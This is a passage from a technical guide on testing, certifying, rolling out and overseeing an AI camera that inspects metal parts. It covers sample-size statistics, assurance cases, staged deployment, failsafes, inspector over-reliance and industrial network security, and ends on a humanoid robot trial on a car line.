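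Testers of conventional software concentrate on the edges of a range, such as 800 and 1,200 lux, and assume the software behaves normally in between. Adelard warns that AI models have failed far from any expected edge, so some tests should use arbitrary values like 930 lux.

A measured miss rate also depends on which conditions the tests cover. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), a pass rate would be a suitable estimate of the real failure rate if failures were equally likely for every input, which they are not. Suppose the camera misses 1% of defects in bright light and 5% in dim light. If the light is dim a tenth of the time, it misses 1.4% overall. If a new night shift makes the light dim half the time, the same camera misses 3%. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operating domain into situations, keeps a separate estimate for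 each, and combines the estimates with how often each situation occurs. The plant could therefore recalculate the total when the shifts change.

Stress tests go beyond the permitted conditions to find where the system fails. Paterson and colleagues describe adding more and more fog to images until the detector no longer meets its requirement. For the camera, engineers could dim the lamp below 800 lux. If the escape rate exceeds its limit at 780 lux, a light sensor that reads slightly high could let the camera run in light that is too dim. If that happens only at 500 lux, the margin is comfortable. Robustness benchmarks can suggest which disturbances to try, but they don't measure this margin.

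Under AMLAS, verification data should also contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than occurs in normal operation. This helps to find faults but makes the data unsuitable for measuring the everyday escape rate, so the plant needs a second, representative set for that.

Simulation lets engineers test events that are too rare or dangerous to stage, such as someone falling into the robot's path. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real computer and controller run while software imitates the camera signal and the machine. Engineers can freeze the image, delay it by two seconds or cut the network connection, and check each time that parts go to manual inspection. Fast computers can run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides which answers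 were right. For example, if the simulator draws every crack darker than the metal, the tests cannot show whether the system detects bright cracks.

Formal verification can prove that small changes to an image won't alter the model's decision, but the proof covers only the images it starts from. Paterson and colleagues report that the methods don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. A mathematically small change may also not match any physical change, although some tools can model real disturbances such as fog. A plant will usually benefit more from verifying its ordinary control logic, for instance by proving that no sequence of signals can send a part marked "unknown" to shipping.

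Last, engineers repeat the tests on the target hardware. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's numbers less precisely, which can reduce the model's performance. Comparing decisions part by part is more sensitive than comparing miss rates, because two versions could each miss ten parts out of 500 but have only three of those parts in common.

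### How many defective parts a test needs

If a camera misses a share *p* of defective parts, the chance that it misses none in a test of *n* independent parts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a camera that misses 2%, the chance of a clean result with 149 parts is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. A clean result therefore shows with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 2%. If the test permits one miss, the two chances add up:

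(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Limit to show | Misses in the test | Defective parts needed | Time to collect them at one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 149 | 5 months |
| 2% | 1 | 236 | 8 months |
| 2% | 2 | 313 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 | 8 years |

A handy approximation for a clean test is 3 divided by the limit.

The line produces 100 defective parts a day, so collecting 149 seems easy. It takes longer when the plant wants the same assurance for one kind of defect, and the last column applies to a kind that turns up daily. Cracked type C parts appear only every other day, and the team has 12. Even if the camera catches all 12, the test shows only that it misses fewer than 22% of such parts. At a 22% miss rate, one cracked type C part would escape about every nine days.

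Taking defective parts from the reject bin would bias this test, just as it would bias calibration. To find 149 defective parts without that bias, inspectors would have to examine about 14,900 randomly chosen parts under a microscope, which would take roughly 500 hours at two minutes each.

#### A good camera can fail the test

The hypothetical camera, which misses exactly 2% of defective parts, would have only a one-in-20 chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 149 defective parts. A better camera that misses 1% would still fail almost four times out of five, so a supplier can reasonably object to the test even though its statistics are correct. The plant would need some 970 defective parts and a rule that allows up to 12 misses to give the better camera about an 80% chance of passing.

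One solution is acceptance sampling, which many plants already use for incoming goods. Before the test, the plant sets two miss rates, the one it wants and the one it won't tolerate. For the camera, these might be 2% and 3.5%. The camera passes if it misses at most 10 of 500 defective parts, because its true miss rate is then below 3.4% with 95% confidence. A camera that misses exactly 2% now has a nearly 60% chance of passing. The other limits in the requirements table need a second figure too.

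Repeated attempts weaken any such test. If a supplier submits five different versions, each with a true miss rate of 2%, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass a test on 149 fresh parts without a miss. Reusing the same parts is worse because the supplier learns from each failure. The plant should agree on the number of attempts in advance and keep some parts back.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) applies the same method with stricter numbers. To show with 99.99% confidence that a detector misses no more than 0.2% of stop signs, engineers test it on 100,000 images and require fewer than 149 misses, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200. The calculation assumes the images are independent, so 100 frames of one sign wouldn't count as 100 examples, and neither would 100 parts scratched by the same chipped tool.

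### Three million hours without a failure

The camera that stops the robot would need an impractical number of test hours. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* is about 3/λ. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives a requirement of 3 million failure-free hours for a limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. This would take a single camera 342 years, or 100 identical cameras nearly three and a half years. One failure during the test would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours.

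The hours also count only if future use resembles past use exactly, the chance of failure stays constant, and someone notices every failure. Ladkin describes developers who assured their assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. For the robot camera, the hardest condition to meet is noticing every failure. If the camera overlooks a person who then walks away unhurt, nobody records the failure, and the hour counts as failure-free.

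According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest level, SIL 4, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

#### What engineers do instead

Most often they leave the stop function to a laser scanner so that they don't have to prove the number. Adelard considers it infeasible at present for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. It concludes that the surrounding system must either tolerate the AI's failures or detect them in time to recover. British nuclear operators must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they may still be able to justify AI that removes more risk than it adds.

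Engineers can also count protection outside the software when they argue that a system is safe. Bishop, a software reliability researcher at City University London, argues that an operator can claim a higher level of safety by counting whatever prevents a failure from becoming an accident, as well as the correction of faults found in operation. If a robot arm's slow speed and padding prevent nine injuries in ten, the same number of failures to detect a person leads to a tenth as many injuries. Engineers also need evidence that the padding provides the protection they claim.

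Another approach combines test results with what engineers already believe. Suppose they are 80% sure that the inspection camera misses 0.5% of defects, and think that otherwise it misses 2%. After 103 defective parts without a miss, Bayes' rule makes them 95% sure of the lower figure. If they had started at 50%, they would need 194 parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a conservative version for self-driving cars, in which high initial confidence could reduce the test mileage to a feasible level. Justifying the 80% is difficult. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) accepts that for extremely strict targets the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs, so the argument would depend more on the prior than on the test.

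Field data can help over time. Herd and colleagues propose running a component in shadow mode, without letting it control anything, and updating the estimate for each situation. Littlewood and Strigini mention the more candid option of setting a less strict requirement for the start of a system's life, which they regard as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. A plant could do this on a small scale by running the robot at a quarter of its speed for the first year, with the agreement of the people who work beside it.

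### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case combines test results with the argument and context that make them relevant. Its top claim is that the system is acceptable for a particular use. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones until a document or test result can support each of them. Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims, strategies, evidence, context and assumptions. A safety case is an assurance case that covers only safety.

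AMLAS supplies ready-made argument patterns with blanks for the details of a system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and the 2025 journal article is a later account. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements fall to the machine learning component.
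2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model.
3. Data: they show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough.
4. Learning: they record why they chose this type of model, these settings and this candidate.
5. Verification: they test the model on independent data, with formal proofs where possible.
6. Deployment: they check the model on its real hardware and plan how to monitor it.

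A problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The article's own example shows how easily the second stage can go wrong. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The example replaces these three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed signs, false signs and position, so a model could miss more signs and still reach the threshold by doing better on the other two. Paterson and colleagues therefore require a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. The inspection camera avoids the problem by keeping separate limits for escapes and false rejects.

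AMLAS covers only safety, and the inspection camera has no safety function, but a plant can use its structure to support a claim about quality. In this short case, the plant set its limits of 2% and 3.5% before the test.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 4 can use camera version 1.3 for part types A, B and C | The claims below hold, and the line stays inside the operating domain | The rows below | A new steel supplier could change the defects |
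| The limits are right | The plant weighed escapes against false rejects and checked the customer's contract | Dated cost calculation, signed by the plant manager | The cost of an escape is an estimate |
| The test parts resemble the line's | They come from tools and dates outside the training data, and the supplier had never seen them | Sampling record and labels from two inspectors | Inspectors found these parts, so defects that they overlook are missing |
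| The camera misses fewer than 3.5% of defective parts | A camera that missed 3.5% would seldom miss as few as 10 in 500 | Test log with 10 misses in 500 | Only 12 parts were cracked type C |
| The installed camera matches the tested one | Both made the same decision for every raw image | Comparison log and response times | The hardware may slow down when hot |
| The line notices when it leaves the domain | Engineers dimmed the lamp and dirtied the lens, and parts went to manual inspection each time | Fault test log | Nobody tested both faults together |

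The last column is the most useful one. If the inspectors overlook 5% of defective parts and the camera misses all of those too, the camera's true escape rate is almost 7%, and 500 more parts checked by the same inspectors wouldn't reveal it. The plant can add parts that customers returned, or examine a sample of accepted parts under a microscope. For the cracked type C parts, it can wait, inspect all type C parts by hand, or accept the risk in writing. Inspecting all 500 type C parts by hand would take nearly 17 hours of work a day to catch a crack that appears every other day. Some plants would accept the risk, but a maker of brake parts shouldn't.

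Teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for pedestrians and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. These applications show that people can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating it and list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and justify the data. In an application to prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed hazards that the design-stage analysis had missed. AMLAS focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Its example is a delivery vehicle, and the planned next step is a physical robot.

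### Who checks the evidence

The supplier can assess itself, the customer can audit the supplier, or both can rely on an outside certifier.

| | Independence | Main cost | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | None, although a separate department helps | A few days of staff time | The supplier has considered the questions on the list |
| Customer audit | Strong, because the customer suffers from a bad camera | Defective parts, inspectors' hours and some expertise | One version's performance on the customer's own parts |
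| Independent certification | Formal, although the supplier usually pays | Fees, months of preparation and repeat audits | Whatever the scheme covers, most often an organisation or a process |

The European ALTAI list is a typical self-assessment. Suppliers will learn something from it if they answer carefully, but they can also complete it in an afternoon with little thought.

An auditor's conclusions depend on how much of the system the auditor can access. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) distinguishes seven levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor sees only the development process and has to rely on checklists. At the second, the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. At the highest, the auditor can examine everything, including the training data and design. A plant that brings its own labelled parts needs only the second level to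 measure the escape rate, so a supplier can't justify refusing the test by citing trade secrets. The plant needs much more access to find out why the camera fails.

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published an assessment catalogue in 2021 that can guide any of these checks. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and privacy. For each dimension, the assessor first considers how much harm a failure could do. Where the risk is low, a short justification is enough. Otherwise the developer sets measurable targets and documents the measures taken in the data, the model, the surrounding system and its operation. The assessor then judges the remaining risk and any conflicts between dimensions. For the inspection camera, most of the report would cover reliability, with only a paragraph on fairness. The catalogue doesn't set an escape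 limit for metal parts, so the plant must set its own. Fraunhofer IAIS later contributed to the MISSION KI quality standard, a voluntary German scheme for AI outside the high-risk class.

Certificates for AI cover different things. Many bodies audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, and EN 18286 also covers the supplier's quality management. In 2021, LNE, France's national testing laboratory, introduced a certificate for the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. The same year, TÜV AUSTRIA, working with the university in Linz, set out a scheme for certifying individual machine learning applications, starting with less critical ones. Certifying the individual application comes closest to what a camera buyer wants. Before paying extra for any certificate, the buyer should ask whether the certifier tested the product itself, and if so, which parts and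 which version.

The version matters because certificates become outdated. Adelard expects almost any change to the training data or process to require complete revalidation. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) compares thirteen audit and assurance frameworks and finds that they rely on documents and lack automated, continuous monitoring. It proposes a framework that turns evidence from running systems into continuous pass-or-fail results. This framework reaches the top level of a benchmark that Lupo, Vo and Locke also designed. The paper focuses mainly on office AI agents that change constantly. Occasional audits can be enough for a fixed inspection camera, provided that someone repeats the acceptance test after each update.

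### Cases that justify a decision already made

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system released, so they look for evidence that supports their claim and arrange it convincingly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this makes safety cases prone to confirmation bias, and that analysts should try to show how a system could be unsafe.

In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had taken years to prepare. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety case had become paperwork to confirm that assumption, and it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

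The same temptation exists in a milder form with the camera. Suppose the plant had set only the 2% limit. The test finds 10 misses in 500, which shows only that the miss rate is no higher than 3.4%. The camera is already on the line and production starts on Monday, so someone changes the claim to "fewer than 3.5%". Every document in the revised case is accurate, but because the claim was changed to fit the result, the test could not have stopped the release.

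Defenders of assurance cases reply that the alternatives have the same weakness, but that it is harder to see. A certificate for following good practice also depends on people who want a pass, and it contains no argument for critics to challenge. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the aviation software rules of the time as requiring a failure probability so low that nobody can prove it, so certifiers adopt some other, insufficient method. They add that good practice doesn't guarantee an ultra-reliable system, and that there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. With an explicit case, critics can at least see where the gap is. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but to make them shorter and rename them "risk cases".

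That reply is correct but incomplete, because a visible gap is useful only if someone looks for it and has the power to act. The plant can make both more likely with a few rules. It sets the limits, the number of attempts and the consequences of failure before anyone sees a result. It gives a person outside the project a few days to challenge the case, and prints that person's objections next to the claims. The quality manager, who can block the release, should not depend on the production manager for a bonus. None of this helps if everyone already believes that the system is safe, as the Nimrod's owners did. A customer can check for that belief by asking the supplier which releases it has stopped because of an assurance case. If a supplier has approved 40 cases and refused none, its cameras may still be excellent, but its cases are weak evidence of that.

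## Putting the system into the plant

After the quality manager approves the release, the camera should at first run without controlling anything. The acceptance test used selected parts and conditions, while the production line adds vibration, competing software and hurried staff. Lee and colleagues list system integration and real-time requirements among the difficulties that models with strong laboratory results face in production. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes practitioners: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". Developers compensate by releasing a model in stages and keeping a quick way to roll it back.

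### From shadow running to full use

During shadow running, the camera system checks parts on the production line and records how it would have sorted them, while inspectors continue to do the sorting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this stage after simulator tests and before a limited "canary" release, in which the new system acts on a small share of cases. An inspection line can add a stage between shadow running and the canary release, in which the system only advises. The conditions in this table are invented.

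| Stage | What the camera does | Move up when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Records decisions that the inspectors can't see | It has kept to its limits for escapes, false rejects and response time for two weeks | – |
| Advice | Shows its result, and an inspector decides on every part | It still meets the limits on parts that inspectors judged without its help | The supplier changes the model, or the plant changes the lens or lamp |
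| Limited automatic action | Diverts its own rejects, but accepts only type A parts on the day shift without an inspector | Every fault that engineers caused on purpose led to the planned response | Unknowns exceed 2% of ordinary parts two days running |
| Full use | Sorts all three part types on every shift | – | A new kind of defect appears, or the fallback fails once |

A single escape isn't a reason to go back, because the plant accepted two a day when it set the limit.

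Most of the work in shadow running is examining the parts on which the camera and the inspectors disagree. Suppose the inspectors miss 5% of defective parts, the camera misses 2%, and their mistakes are independent. On an average day the camera alone rejects 99 good parts and about five defective ones, and the inspectors alone catch about two. Someone has to examine these 106 parts, which takes three and a half hours at two minutes each. A random sample of the parts that both accept also needs checking, since both would probably miss a faint crack.

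*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents, such as robots, first in an isolated environment and then in shadow mode. In each run, shadow mode exposed about 25 problems that the isolated tests had missed. In 17 of them, the agent's behaviour had drifted from its policy, and in eight, its repeated attempts became unstable only under live timing. The isolated tests had already found every case in which recovery from errors got worse, so a plant shouldn't drop those tests.

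The advice stage can easily produce misleading evidence, because inspectors who see the camera's result will agree with it more often, whether or not it is right. The screen should therefore hide the result for a random tenth of the parts until the inspector has decided. This gives about ten defective parts a day with two separate judgements. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system in which people first review every case, and cases where the AI and the reviewers reliably agree can later skip review. On the camera line, a crack that both the camera and the inspector missed would count as agreement, and so as a reason to remove the inspector. Results confirmed under a microscope are a better basis for that decision.

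The camera can divert its own rejects early because an inspector re-checks each of them. Automatic acceptance should come later, because nobody inspects the part after that. Two weeks of live running also include only about seven cracked type C parts, too few to show much about how well the camera detects them, even if it moves to the next stage without trouble.

*AI Application Operations* (2026) holds that accountability for the business outcome is essential in deciding whether a model moves to the next stage. It allows either a person to decide or an automatic decision based on agreed service levels. A plant does better with stricter rules for moving forward than for moving back. Moving forward should require the quality manager's signature, but any inspector, or the software itself, should be able to send the camera back a stage without paperwork, so the previous version has to remain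 available. In *A Self-Evolving Defect Detection Framework for Industrial Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), the detector that inspects solar panels runs separately from the software that retrains it, switches to a new version only after validation, and can return to the old one. Engineers should rehearse and time that return during an ordinary shift before full use begins.

### Containing an unreliable component

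Even a camera that reaches full use will sometimes fail, so the line around it has to keep the damage small. This takes four layers of ordinary engineering:

- **Input checks.** Before the model receives an image, conventional software confirms that the light is within 800 to 1,200 lux, that the production order names a permitted part and that the image is new. Otherwise a frozen camera could supply the same picture of a good part all night.
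- **Limits on output.** The line controller recognises only "accept", "reject" and "unknown", each with a part number and a time, and treats anything else as unknown. Where a model adjusts a quantity, the limits are numerical. A furnace controller might follow a model's suggestions only between 840 and 860 °C, and by no more than 2 °C a minute.
- **An independent safety controller.** A switch on the guard around the reject arm cuts the arm's power through its own conventional circuit, which has no connection to the camera.
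- **A fallback.** When a check fails, parts go to manual inspection. If inspectors can't keep up, the belt stops.

In its guidance on operational technology, CISA similarly asks operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to conventional automation or manual control, and to limit AI's active control without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

Whether a missing message is dangerous depends on what the arm does by default. If it moves only on a "reject" message, a failed camera lets every part through to shipping. The controller should instead divert every part unless it has received a fresh "accept" for that part. A sensor behind the arm can stop the belt if it detects a part that should have been diverted.

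These safeguards don't catch the two defective parts that the model accepts on an average day, because in each case the image is well lit and the "accept" is on time and correctly formatted. The furnace model could likewise keep the furnace at 860 °C all week, wasting gas without breaking a limit. Containment only handles failures that something else can detect, so the model's own error rate still has to be tolerable.

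### Three faults on the camera line

If the reject arm stands 0.8 metres after the camera, a part moving at 0.2 metres per second reaches it in four seconds. The controller therefore waits three seconds for an answer and leaves one second for the arm.

At 11:00 the test plate's contrast is 84% of its clean value, below the limit of 90%. The controller marks new parts as unknown and blocks the roughly 417 parts made since the last good image at 10:00. Blocking them works only if they are still in the building, so the plant has to keep each hour's output in separate containers until the next plate image passes. Inspectors would need almost 14 hours to examine the blocked parts closely, while running them past the cleaned camera again takes about 35 minutes, at one part every five seconds. Photographing the plate every ten minutes would cut the number of blocked parts to about 70.

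If the model takes ten seconds to judge an image, the controller diverts the part for a manual check after three seconds. By the time the result arrives, the next part is on its way to the arm, so the controller discards the result because the part numbers don't match. After three timeouts in ten minutes, the controller switches the line to manual inspection and calls maintenance. The images are still usable, so an inspector can judge them on a screen. In the Siemens factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, workers took about five seconds per image, and this line produces a part every 8.6 seconds. One person could keep up for a while, although the Siemens workers had AI scores to help them and their sessions lasted at most 35 minutes.

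The effect of a network failure depends on where the model runs. If it runs in the supplier's cloud, all decisions stop. If it runs on a computer beside the line, the camera keeps working and stores its records locally, but it can't receive the next production order. When the part type next changes, the input check fails and parts go to manual inspection. A broken cable between the camera and the controller has to be detected separately. The camera computer can send the controller a signal every second, and the controller diverts all parts after three missing signals.

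All three faults fill the reject container. If every part goes into it, a 50-part container fills within about seven minutes, so it needs a sensor that stops the belt. The plant should work out beforehand how many minutes of each fault it can tolerate.

Automatic sorting shouldn't resume just because the fault has disappeared, or the line may switch back and forth for hours. An operator could first send ten marked parts through, five good and five defective, and check that each is sorted correctly. This shows that the camera and arm work again, but ten parts are far too few to show that the escape rate is still 2%.

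### Human oversight as a job

Frameworks call for human oversight, which takes hours of work on the line. Re-inspecting the 197 daily rejects takes about 2.2 hours in each of three shifts, and unknowns can double that. The work also comes in bursts. If a chipped tool scratches every part for 20 minutes, the inspector receives about 139 rejects, which take more than four and a half hours to check. If the plant has staffed for the average load, unchecked parts will pile up and the inspector will rush.

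Hurrying is dangerous here because inspectors can release defective parts that the camera caught. If they wrongly release one in ten of the 98 defective parts in the reject bin, nearly ten defective parts a day return to shipping, about five times as many as the camera misses. Even a 2% mistake rate would double the number of defective parts that leave the line. The plant's limit should therefore apply to the camera and the inspectors together.

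#### Trusting too much and too little

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the human-factors research, which distinguishes over-reliance on automation from disuse, often a result of false alarms. If half the parts a system rejects are good, an inspector has good reason to rely on it less.

Striking figures on over-reliance come from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of cases rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

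Other results are much milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's advice. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times to the right answer and 38 times to the wrong one, so they abandoned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't change that rate but made the errors larger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found signs of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks similar to their own work. The mammogram results show that experts can also over-rely on AI, but a plant shouldn't assume that its inspectors will follow a camera system's advice as blindly as those radiologists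 did.

The Siemens workers had the opposite problem. Those who saw only the AI's score reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on good and defective products) of 88.6%, while the AI alone reached 95.6%. They overruled 6.5% of its correct predictions, and because most predictions were correct, this hurt their results more than accepting wrong ones did. Workers who also saw a heatmap reached 96.3%. They overruled only 1.4% of the correct predictions, and they overruled 96.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 86.4% in the group without heatmaps. In the same paper's experiment with radiologists, however, those with heatmaps overruled slightly fewer of the wrong predictions (50.8% against 57.7%), so an explanation can evidently also make a wrong answer more convincing.

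#### Making the override usable

The inspection screen should require the same effort to confirm a reject as to release the part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If confirming a reject takes one click and releasing the part takes a form, the plant will scrap good parts. Making release the easier option would let defects out. To balance the effort, the screen could ask the inspector to mark the defect when confirming a reject, and to confirm having looked at each side of the part when releasing it.

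Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Doing this for every part would be tedious, but the plant can do it for a sample of parts, as in the advice stage.

The known error rates offer another check. CISA recommends comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. On this line about half the rejects are good, so a team that confirms 95% of them is probably no longer inspecting them properly. The plant can also add a few known defective parts to the bin each day, with the inspectors' knowledge. It should use the confirmation rate and the share of these parts caught to adjust staffing and breaks. Using them to rate individual inspectors could turn the camera into a system for evaluating workers, which carries legal duties.

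Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's recognition of human fallibility vague. Awareness alone won't help an inspector with 139 parts in the bin, and the provider doesn't decide how many inspectors the plant employs.

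Inspectors who are allowed to switch off the camera will not make the 30-second switch to manual inspection if the lost output counts against their shift's bonus. They should not need a supervisor's permission, and one line should be enough to record the switch afterwards. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual skills and suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. An hour of unaided inspection each week would maintain inspectors' skills.

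Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. If somebody steps in front of a robot and the camera fails to detect them, an operator watching a screen can't intervene in time. That protection has to be automatic, but the operator can usefully keep the robot switched off until someone has found the fault.

### Security where AI meets the machines

An AI system tends to connect previously isolated machines to servers and suppliers outside the plant. On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on using AI in operational technology. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the network design to the operator.

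IEC 62443, the international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, is more specific about that design. The plant groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and defines every permitted connection, or conduit, between them. It then sets a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against accidental or casual misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources). For the camera, the conduits could look like this:

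| Connection | What may pass |
|---|---|
| Camera computer to line controller | The three permitted messages and the signal that the camera is working |
| Line controller to camera computer | Part number and belt speed |
| Camera computer to safety controller | Nothing |
| Camera computer to office network or supplier | Copies of images and logs, outward only |
| Supplier to camera computer | Nothing by default; approved files and supervised sessions |

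An attacker who takes over the camera computer could then still send false "accepts", but couldn't reprogram the line controller or disable the guard.

CISA prefers "push-based" designs, in which the plant sends data out and nothing outside has standing access to the control network. The strictest version is a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. A cloud model that returns an "accept" for each part can't work behind a diode because it needs a path back into the plant. A model that runs beside the line doesn't need that path, and the supplier can train its successor elsewhere on exported images. A language model for maintenance questions can also work on exported copies, and CISA expects most such models to be used this way.

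Before installing a new model version, a plant engineer can receive the file in a buffer area, scan it, verify the supplier's digital signature and compare its checksum with that of the version that passed the tests. These checks show whether anyone has altered the file since those tests, but not whether someone poisoned the training data before the supplier signed it. Only provenance records and the plant's own tests offer any protection against that.

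CISA lists what to demand from suppliers in the contract. Suppliers should provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and state where the product's AI models are hosted. They should also notify the plant if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The plant should control whether the supplier trains on its data. It should also be able to switch AI features off, which matters when equipment comes with built-in AI that the plant never asked for.

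Remote access is often the weakest conduit, because a supplier's technician may need to fix a camera from another country at night. CISA would route such connections through the plant's existing jump host, an intermediate computer that controls entry to the machine network. The plant can open a session for a named person, limit it to two hours, record it and close it afterwards. If the technician changes the model or its settings, the camera goes back to shadow running. The logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that an investigator can distinguish them from the technician's.

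The IEC series also has parts for suppliers' development processes and for service companies, so a buyer can ask for certificates of compliance with those parts. But the series covers control systems in general, so a component could comply with it and still contain a badly trained model. CISA notes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. A plant therefore has to combine the two sets of standards itself.

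### What 96% means on a car line

A recent trial shows how much a success rate leaves unknown. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. The company had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026), a humanoid robot took metal parts from randomly filled boxes and arranged them in trays in the order the cars on the line needed them. One model followed the workflow while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

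The setting makes this stronger evidence than a laboratory score. In 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive reports only a small drop in performance on the real line after a few weeks of additional training. Apptronik sells the robot, but a small drop is plausible given the trial's 96% success rate. That rate applies only to this task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives the model's success rates on others, including 93% for closing a toolbox (up from 0% with the previous model), 75% for taking down a hanging cup (up from 29%) and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan (up from 0%). With gains this large, any verdict on these robots may soon be out of date.

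凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the companies did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the trial or the pace of the line. If a 96% success rate came from 25 attempts, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 80% and 99.9%, whereas with 1,000 attempts it would lie between about 95% and 97%.

What counts as one success also matters. If a success is one correctly placed part and a tray holds ten, about a third of trays will contain a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. If a success is a complete tray of ten, the robot places each part correctly about 99.6% of the time.

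At 60 attempts an hour, a 4% failure rate means a failure every 25 minutes. A robot that drops a bracket, notices and calls for help might need a minute of somebody's time. If it puts the wrong bracket in the tray and carries on, a worker finds the mistake at the car and the line may have to stop. Abel writes that people do this job practically without errors, but gives no measured rate. A plant would need to know how many failures the robot noticed itself, how long each recovery took and how often a person stepped in.

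For now the trial is a proof of concept, comparable at most to the limited automatic action in the camera's release plan. The 96% also doesn't measure the risk of injury, because a robot could place every bracket correctly and still strike the person next to it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that the company's models can detect people entering the robot's working area and are designed to stop, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A plant that uses the robot near people still needs a conventional safeguard that stops the robot independently of the model.

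## Operating, changing and retiring the system

The camera now sorts every part on every shift, and its sorting can get worse even if nobody changes the model. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) lists degrading sensors and changed process settings among the causes of drift, in addition to the new suppliers and worn tools mentioned earlier.

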